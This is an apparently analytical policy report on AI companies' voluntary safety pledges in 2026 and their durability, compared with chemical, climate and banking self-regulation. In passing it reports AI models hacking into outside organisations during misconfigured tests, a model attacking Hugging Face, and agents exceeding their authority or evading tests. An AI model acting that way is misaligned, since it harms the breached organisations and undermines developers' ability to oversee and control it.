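In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's first pause, this one followed an incident. Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* recounts.

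On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

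The delay also took staff time at Anthropic. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Anthropic's policy did not require any delay. Under version 3.4, the company has to wait only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors are careful, and Amodei's description of the race rules out a clear lead. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February, then delayed a model in November for reasons the old commitment was meant to cover. Supporters of the new policy can fairly say that Anthropic did not need the promise to act well. But Anthropic chose when to delay the model and for how long, and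 it can resume in January whether or not its security has improved enough.

Meta's case is harder to assess. In early August it disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system during a test that an independent company had set up wrongly, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He used the delay to suggest that the industry did not need to slow down. Because the delay helps Meta make that argument, his statement is weaker evidence than OpenAI's dated posts, which describe what stopped and what kept running.

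Neither Google nor xAI is known to have paused training in these months. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). The restriction could be a precaution or an ordinary staged launch. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), five days after OpenAI's announcement about Astra. Either company may have delayed something without announcing it, and a company's framework does not require a pause if its models have not reached a threshold. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without any assurance that Google and xAI would do the same.

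### Why the companies stopped

One could read these events as proof that companies keep their safety pledges even when no government requires it. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence for this reading. The company acted within a day of its finding, used the level it had defined in advance, and restricted a model that had not been involved in any incident. In June 2025, it had already announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High level for biology. Before 20 July 2026, it had also paused access to an internal model built to work alone for long periods, after noticing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It restored access once it had improved the tests and safeguards. That pause was small, but it came before the public knew that OpenAI was behind the attack on Hugging Face.

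The incidents explain the broader halts better. OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters as soon as it learned of the July attack, and it stopped training its most capable models after the September failure. It insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, and for Astra that is plausible. But The Next Web reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had underestimated the model involved in the attack and so had not monitored it. Without the attack, OpenAI would probably have underestimated such models for longer. The framework had been in force for more than a year by then and had not led the company to monitor all of this work.

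The companies also faced plenty of government pressure, though little of it came from the White House. OpenAI announced its Astra pause four days after fifteen state attorneys general told it by letter to stop testing advanced hacking abilities. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI did not simply comply, since it kept testing Astra's hacking abilities through August under stricter security.

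Federal officials had given the companies other reasons for caution. In June the Commerce Department's licensing demand had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so OpenAI knew the government could act against a company with an unusually capable hacking model. The FTC had opened its inquiry over the summer, and members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to test Astra with "relevant government agencies". No federal official is publicly known to have asked OpenAI to stop training, but these threats gave it a reason to show that it could restrain itself.

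SB 53 probably had less influence on the pauses, because the rule OpenAI cited for Astra is in its voluntary framework, not the one it keeps for that law. Lawsuits may have had more influence on what OpenAI published later. California sued on 16 November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI published a long account of its safeguards two days later. The pauses had ended before California sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain them, though the investigations that preceded it might have encouraged the second one.

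Customers had conflicting interests. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, a drawback no company accepts lightly. But few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its authority on their own systems. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore slightly less of a sacrifice, because the flaw was bad for sales as well as for safety. A harder test would be holding back a model that was dangerous because it did exactly what paying customers wanted.

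A coming stock market listing could also make a company more or less cautious, because investors dislike lawsuits and runaway models but also dislike delays. The only public link between OpenAI's listing and its safety work is the Financial Times report on the preparedness team, where the listing apparently led to a leaner organisation rather than a more cautious one. Neither OpenAI's posts nor Amodei's explanation of the delay mentions demands from staff. Employees may well have argued for the pauses in private, but nothing public shows that pressure from them caused the pauses.

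No company is publicly known to have cited the Seoul commitments as a reason for pausing training or withholding a model. OpenAI explained the Astra decisions at length in posts on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September without mentioning Seoul. In February 2025, it had presented its Preparedness Framework as progress on its Seoul commitments. OpenAI was arguably keeping those commitments by following the framework in the Astra decisions, but it might have done the same without the summit, because it had already limited the development of models at the Critical risk level five months before Seoul.

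OpenAI does mention some of its pledges. In November it announced that it would give four outside organisations deep access to its models and internal systems, and wrote that this supported its commitments under the 2026 White House accord, then seven weeks old.

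## The new voluntary pledges of 2026

AI companies made at least four new voluntary pledges in 2026. None of them repeats the central promise of the Seoul commitments, to hold back a model that the company cannot make safe. American companies have begun to describe their safety work in terms of the September White House accord instead of the Seoul commitments. In November, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not renew them.

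### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth AI summit took place in New Delhi the week before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. At the summit, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which had all signed in Seoul, accepted the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI joined them, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

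The new voluntary pledges of 2026 contain only two commitments, which Nolan (2026) describes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Companies agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, so that policymakers and researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their models better in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. Both commitments are useful, but neither concerns severe risks, so a company could keep both while releasing a model that exceeds every threshold in its own safety framework.

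Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people at the summit had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

Washington was only partly responsible for the change of subject. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces a gradual shift from existential risks at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to the spread of AI and its use for development at the New Delhi summit. The latter was also the first held in the Global South, where access to AI is a more pressing concern than in the countries that build frontier models.

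The American delegation did not want to reverse the shift. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected centralised global oversight and encouraged other countries to build their AI systems on American technology. The United States then endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, as did China, Russia and more than 80 other countries, MeriTalk reported. It had refused to sign a comparable text in Paris a year earlier. The administration was apparently willing to join an international statement on AI as long as it did not lead to international oversight.

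### The promise to admit embedded evaluators

On 12 September, after a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

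This pledge addresses a weakness of the Seoul commitments. Outsiders cannot see whether a company has stopped a training run, but someone working inside the company might. How much this helps depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they can see, and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report shows why the freedom to publish matters, because METR disagreed with the public version after reading the unredacted one. But METR had that access before Amodei made his promise, so the review is not evidence that Anthropic has kept it.

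OpenAI has since taken the clearest step by agreeing in November to admit four outside organisations. But it tied that agreement to the White House accord, which also requires outside evaluation, so it is hard to tell which of the two promises led to the agreement.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within days, which suggests that companies will readily follow a rival when a promise requires fairly little sacrifice. Working with evaluators takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it does not make a company fall behind. Coordinating the pace of development would require a much larger sacrifice, and it remained a proposal.

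### The White House accord

Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.) Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta.

The text is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agrees to set up:

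1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
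4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agree to meet to establish standards and best practices. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to write these steps into law later. It adds that the companies are committed to the controls whether or not anyone requires them. That is firmer than the White House commitments of 2023, which the companies "intended" to keep until regulation was in place.

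Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord against companies that break it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord also provides for no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who each check different things.

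The people involved disagreed about whether the accord was complete. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, but David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as finished and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### How the accord compares with Seoul

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
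|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | None |
| Promise to halt | No development or deployment if no mitigation suffices | None; the company fixes the problems it finds |
| Publication | A safety framework by a fixed date, and public reports | None; internal teams and auditors report to the board |
| Outside assessment | Where appropriate; the company explains what part outsiders play, "if at all" | An independent auditor or evaluator |
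| Oversight inside the company | Assigned responsibility and resources | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Foreign governments | Britain and South Korea announced the pledge; thresholds should align with relevant international agreements | No role |
| Signatories | 20 companies, nine of them from outside the United States | Six companies, all American |
| Later legislation | No provision | "May make sense" |

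The accord is stronger than the Seoul text on oversight. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII of the Seoul text by explaining that no outsider had assessed its models, but that explanation would not satisfy the accord. The board committee is also new. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an advisory group of senior staff makes recommendations to the same executives who want to launch the product. Independent directors have less reason to accept a problem to meet a launch date.

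The first layer also fills a gap in federal policy. The accord lists the three subjects that the Commerce Department assigned to CAISI in 2025 and adds alignment and unintended hacking, so it also covers models that act against their developers' wishes. The reason for the additions is almost certainly the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies. Infosecurity Magazine notes that three of the six signatories had disclosed cases in which their models went beyond a test environment.

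But the auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended. Suppose a hypothetical company, Tarn Labs, signs the accord and finds that its new model makes novices six times as likely to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. The auditor confirms that Tarn measured this correctly, the board committee reads both reports, and Tarn releases the model. This would have broken Tarn's promise under the Seoul commitments, because Tarn had set its own threshold at a fivefold increase. Under the accord, the release is not a clear violation unless the sixfold increase counts as an issue to fix, and Tarn decides whether it does.

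The lack of a duty to publish matters less for the largest developers, because California's SB 53 requires them to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The public therefore depends for this information on a state law of a kind that the White House has tried to override.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the accord adds no new company to those that have made a safety pledge. Five of the eleven American companies on the Seoul list did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House meeting, but neither company signed. The other three are IBM, Inflection AI and Magic.

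The accord does not cancel the companies' Seoul commitments, and the six are still committed to publishing their thresholds and to the halt in paragraph IV. But the accord may replace those commitments in practice. OpenAI once presented its safety framework as progress on its Seoul commitments, but it cited the accord when it announced its outside evaluators.

### How far the government came back

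The accord was part of a wider return of federal interest in frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House had called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August to settle a testing framework, which it has not published, and that this annoyed smaller laboratories.

Trump still opposed binding federal legislation when he signed the accord, and he rejected calls to slow down because he wanted to keep America's lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. Congress was no closer to passing a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force.

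The Federal Trade Commission could in principle give the accord some legal force. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed the agency's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry had begun weeks earlier, so it was not started to enforce the accord. But the law against deceiving consumers is easier to apply to the accord than to the Seoul commitments. The signatories say they want to build trust "with customers and the public", which makes it harder to argue that they were addressing only governments. It is also much easier for a lawyer to establish whether a company has an outside auditor or a board committee than whether it has kept a risk tolerable.

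It is unclear whether the FTC would bring such a case. Duball noted that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

Private lawsuits may matter more. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that voluntary commitments can shape what courts and others expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign them. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. In a future case, a plaintiff could ask why a developer had no outside auditor when six of its peers had called such audits "critical".

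On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members too. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports Trump saying that the force would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes its remit as making "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". That task concerns dangers to the country, and the force could do it well without asking Google or xAI for an audit report.

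On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Arnold & Porter considers the definition the part of the order that could matter, because if Congress adopted a broader or narrower one, existing laws would cover different products. In late November Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

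The administration also resumed international cooperation on AI, this time on security. In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chains from theft and hostile acquisition, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*. The signatories included Britain and South Korea, the two governments that had announced the Seoul commitments. Protecting AI technology in this way does not make a company's own models safer.

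### What the companies have done about the accord

OpenAI's agreement with its four outside organisations corresponds to the third layer and was, by early December, the best-documented step any signatory had taken under the accord. The accord sets no deadline and does not ask companies to announce anything, so others may have appointed auditors or board committees without the public knowing. Nobody can therefore draw up a list like METR's, which showed within weeks which companies had missed the Seoul deadline.

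Even a visible audit may not show that the accord changed a company's behaviour, because some laboratories already used outside evaluators. It would be better evidence if Meta, xAI or Nvidia let an independent body examine its training controls for the first time and publish its conclusions.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is the closest thing to a successor to the Seoul commitments, which it lists among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promise mechanisms to shut down a model, including during training and internal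 use.

The last promise resembles paragraph IV of the Seoul text but is considerably weaker, because it commits a developer to being able to stop a model without specifying when the developer must do so. OpenAI's Control Room would seem to satisfy this promise even if OpenAI never used it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considered it too weak. According to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026), the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

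Another clause commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. Such standards exist in Europe, but the clause means little for an American company until the US government adopts some. Its strength therefore depends on the company's home government.

The list of signatories changed within a day. It first had six governments and ten companies, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's version from the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. Five of the twenty Seoul signatories are on both lists: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

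The US government did not sign, although Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, took part in the discussions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed anyway, which shows that American companies will still make a safety pledge to foreign governments when their own stays out. Signing did little to defy the administration, because Bessent had taken part and the text commits the companies to little that they were not already doing. Google and Meta, which had signed the accord in September, did not sign in Paris, and neither did xAI or Nvidia.

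### Will a domestic pledge last longer?

The accord could plausibly outlast the Seoul commitments, because the American government has far more power over American companies than Britain or South Korea does. It buys their products, controls their exports and can investigate them. In June it took two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter. An executive who has signed a document beside the president also has good reason not to embarrass him. The accord covers several of the companies that compete most directly with one another, so a company that pays for audits knows that its main American rivals have promised to do the same. Congress could also turn the four layers into law binding on American companies, which no foreign summit can do.

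The 2023 White House commitments are the best evidence against this. Companies made those to their home government too, while it was considering regulation, and Wang and colleagues could find public evidence for only about half of what the average company had promised. Eighteen months later, a new president took office who had no interest in them. The accord depends even more on one president, because he signed it himself and has tied it to his own name for the technology. His support for AI policy can also be brief. In the spring, a few phone calls stopped an order that he had invited executives to watch him sign.

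An international pledge has the advantage that more than one government backs it. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that commitments like Seoul's could eventually create an informal consensus across the global industry. Six American companies cannot create one among themselves. After the US government lost interest, British parliamentarians could still accuse Google of breaking its word, and France could still build on the text in November 2026. The advantage has been small so far, because the British government declined to say whether Google was in breach and the French declaration dropped the thresholds.

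The accord will probably remain formally in force while Trump is president, mainly because it is easy to comply with. It is less likely to make a company give something up. The federal government can punish a company that ignores its auditor, but Trump wants to stay ahead of China, and a punishment that delayed an American model would work against that goal.

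## What happened to voluntary pledges in other industries when governments changed

The Seoul commitments have been without Washington's support for less than two years, a short time in which to judge whether companies will keep them. Chemical companies, factories and banks have longer records with voluntary pledges, and some of their governments also changed course. Scholars disagree about why companies keep such pledges, and therefore about what companies will do when their government loses interest.

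### Two theories of why companies keep their pledges

One theory holds that companies regulate themselves because they expect the state to step in if they fail, a condition called the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied self-regulation by industry in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation makes companies willing to take part. But in Europe's intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by a mixture of ship, rail and road, a sudden and credible threat of legislation hindered self-regulation.

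The rival theory is that private rules can last without the home government's support because markets, reputation and foreign regulators sustain them. *Private Environmental Governance in Hard Times* (2011) describes "regulatory capitalism", in which governments delegate regulatory duties to companies and other private bodies. A company in such a system may care more about its customers, its investors and the rules in its export markets than about its own legislature. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they imposed codes on their members only in industries that people saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. But she counts the government among those who distrusted these industries, so her finding is consistent with both theories.

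An example shows what each theory predicts. Suppose a pledge costs a company $10 million a year to keep. Breaking it would lose the company $4 million in business and raise the chance of a new law by 20 percentage points. If that law would cost the company $40 million, the added risk has an expected cost of $8 million. Breaking the pledge would then cost $12 million in total, so the company keeps it. Once the government rules out legislation, breaking the pledge costs only the $4 million in lost business, so the company breaks it, though it would still keep a pledge that cost $3 million.

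The rival theory makes the same calculation with different amounts. If the company would lose $11 million through the reactions of customers and foreign regulators to a broken pledge, the home government's loss of interest doesn't change the company's decision. A hostile government, however, adds to the cost of keeping the pledge.

Under both theories, companies keep easy pledges and drop demanding ones that nobody can check, so the AI companies' record on those pledges does not help to choose between the theories. The theories differ over demanding pledges that outsiders can check. If the shadow of hierarchy (the threat of government regulation) matters most, these pledges should lapse in the country whose government has changed course and hold elsewhere. If markets matter most, companies with the same customers should behave alike wherever they are based. Signatories from other countries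 did no better than American ones at publishing safety frameworks by February 2025. This fits the market theory slightly better, but it is weak evidence because a framework takes little effort to write.

The sum also leaves out a problem that Lenox (2004) emphasises in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. When self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, for instance through a law that applies to every company. In an industry with hundreds of companies, one company's breach hardly changes the chance of such a law, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

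### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care closely resembles the AI companies' safety frameworks. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, when the industry's reputation was collapsing. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which together contain more than 100 management practices.

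The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but did not specify the results they had to achieve. A member had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but chose its own target. It also assessed its own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a member for persistent violations but had never done so by the late 1990s.

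King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

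The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it did not speed up their improvement.

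Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in this period, but non-members cut theirs about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, and members only about 2 points faster. A report that covered only members would have shown great progress and missed this difference. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all have signed it.

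The study measures emissions rather than accidents or worker safety, and its models explain only a small part of the differences in improvement. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

American environmental regulators were active throughout Responsible Care, so it is not a case of a government losing interest. That makes it a problem for the simple form of both theories, because the companies had reason to fear regulation and cared about their reputation, yet members did no better than companies that had promised nothing. King and Lenox explain that the companies were protecting their image, which they could do without reducing pollution as long as outsiders couldn't easily check.

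King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did reduce the risk of accidents, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees. The institute had fewer members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. In the 2021 model of an AI race, voluntary agreements likewise worked once somebody punished the signatories that broke them.

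The chemical industry seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Nick Basta describes in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* how Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their results do not apply to the stricter programme.

### Inspection and threats under the Clean Air Act

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) addresses more directly what happens when a government relaxes its oversight. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to regulating themselves, and the study examines when such commitments led to better compliance.

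Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law, where the public most needed self-regulation to work, were significantly less likely to keep theirs. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

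Together with Héritier and Eckert's finding, this suggests that threats get companies to sign pledges, while inspections get companies to honour them. A company that signs to escape punishment has achieved its aim once it signs. Inspecting competitors matters too, probably because a company is more willing to spend money on a promise if it knows that its rivals cannot secretly avoid the same expense. The result might also partly reflect which companies volunteer, since managers who promise something without a threat may have wanted to do it anyway, but that would not explain why inspecting competitors matters.

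For AI companies, the most damaging part of Washington's change of course may then have been the lack of inspection, which started before Trump. Biden's reporting requirement was the closest thing to federal surveillance of frontier developers, and it lasted about 15 months. CAISI's voluntary tests are a weak substitute. The Seoul commitments at least started well on Short and Toffel's second condition, because no government had threatened the companies with sanctions if they refused to sign. The 2026 White House accord is a less clear case. Trump was not threatening the six signatories with a law, but several were under investigation when they signed.

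### Climate pledges after the Paris withdrawal

On 1 June 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Within days, hundreds of American companies joined states, cities and universities in a declaration called "We Are Still In", which promised to keep supporting climate action to meet the treaty's goals. The United States formally left in November 2020 and rejoined under Joe Biden early the next year.

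The companies made a new promise because their government had given up its own, which fits the rival theory well, but the promise was also easy to make. The treaty had never placed duties on companies, and the declaration set no emissions target for any of them. Many companies could make progress by buying wind and solar power, which was becoming cheaper anyway. The administration was loosening federal emissions rules, but it mostly left companies free to promise what they liked.

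Very little is known about how much the declaration changed what individual companies did. A signature shows only that a company wanted to be on the list. National emissions figures do not reveal the declaration's effect either. American greenhouse gas emissions were about as high in 2019 as in 2017, and the steep fall in 2020 was mainly due to the pandemic. Even a steady decline would have had several possible causes, including state laws and the replacement of coal by cheaper gas. Of the four tests of durability, the declaration passes the test of standing, but there is too little evidence to judge it on conduct.

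Foreign and state law filled part of the gap. A manufacturer that sold cars in Europe or California still had to meet emissions rules there, whatever the federal government did. Such a company gave up little by promising to keep to its emissions plans, because those rules would have required much of what it planned anyway.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

American banks behaved differently when Trump won again in 2024. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group set up in April 2021, asked its members to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members. Terra Daily reports that six major American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, quit after the election, followed by Canadian and Japanese lenders. The six left before Trump took office, so they were responding to what they expected from his presidency.

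The alliance tried to adapt by issuing guidance in April 2025 that gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). UBS, a founding member from Switzerland, still left on 7 August. Three weeks later the alliance's steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing the membership organisation with a set of guidance, according to the UN's finance initiative, UNEP FI (2025). The alliance closed on 3 October. Its guidance remains public, and Bloomberg Law's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) notes that individual banks can still use it to set targets.

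The main difference from 2017 was that some American lawmakers were hostile to the alliance. They alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Whether or not a court would have agreed, membership now carried a legal risk that a bank could remove by resigning. European rules require banks to manage and disclose climate risks, but they neither obliged a New York bank to stay in the alliance nor compensated it for that risk.

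The shadow theory has more trouble explaining why banks from other countries left. Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections* says the alliance lost major members in Britain and Canada as well as the United States. The British and Canadian governments had not turned against climate policy as Washington had. But large international banks do business in America, and once their American competitors had left, staying meant accepting limits that those competitors no longer shared. If that was the reason, markets and foreign governments can spread a retreat as easily as they can support a pledge. The rival theory too readily assumes that they will keep pledges in place.

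A bank can leave an alliance and still pursue its aims. When UBS (2025) withdrew, it said that its ambition to be a leader in sustainability was unchanged. Such statements are easy to make, and an assessment published three weeks after the alliance closed gives reason to doubt them. It evaluated banks' climate policies on 77 indicators and found "little progress or weakened action" (TPI Centre, *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds*, 2025). No bank in the assessment had committed to end all its activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and 61% had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. These figures do not separate banks that left the alliance from banks that stayed, but they do suggest that the alliance never obtained the most demanding promises from its members.

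### Where the comparison with AI companies holds

| Case | Home government | Did foreign law fill the gap? | Cost of keeping the pledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Active regulator | There was no gap | Each company chose its own targets | Members improved no faster than others |
| American climate pledges after 2017 | Mostly indifferent to company pledges | Partly, with state law | Often low | Declaration stood; delivery mostly unknown |
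| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2024–2025 | Hostile lawmakers | No | Legal risk and lost business | Mass departures, then closure |
| Seoul commitments, 2025–2026 | Mostly indifferent | Partly, with state law | Low for publishing, high for halting | Documents remained; promises to halt weakened |

The Seoul commitments most resemble the climate pledges of 2017. In both cases, the administration withdrew its own support but did not particularly object to companies keeping their promises, and hardly any company renounced them. The EU Code of Practice and SB 53 now reinforce safety frameworks, as European and Californian emissions rules reinforced carmakers' climate promises. The resemblance is a reason to expect companies to keep saying they stand by the Seoul commitments, but not to expect them to make sacrifices to fulfil them.

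The banking case shows what could happen if an indifferent government became hostile. The banks belonged to an organisation that gave them a common aim, which made it easier to accuse them of collusion. The Seoul signatories each set their own limits, so they have less to fear from antitrust law. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down, as Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, would be much more exposed to it. King and Lenox mention that antitrust rules already limited how far chemical companies could punish one another for breaking their codes. So the kind of promise that would best protect a careful AI company from careless rivals is also the easiest for a hostile government to attack.

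### Where it breaks down

Far fewer companies build frontier AI than make chemicals. This should help AI pledges last, because a lapse by one leading developer can be enough to provoke a law, whereas a small chemical company could expect nobody to notice its emissions. Economists have long argued that small groups cooperate more easily, since one member may care enough about the result to do more than its share. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators before any rival had agreed to do so fits that pattern. But AI companies' main worry is that a cautious company will lose the market to a reckless one, and having few rivals makes each one's progress more threatening. The nuclear operators were also few, but they did not face that risk.

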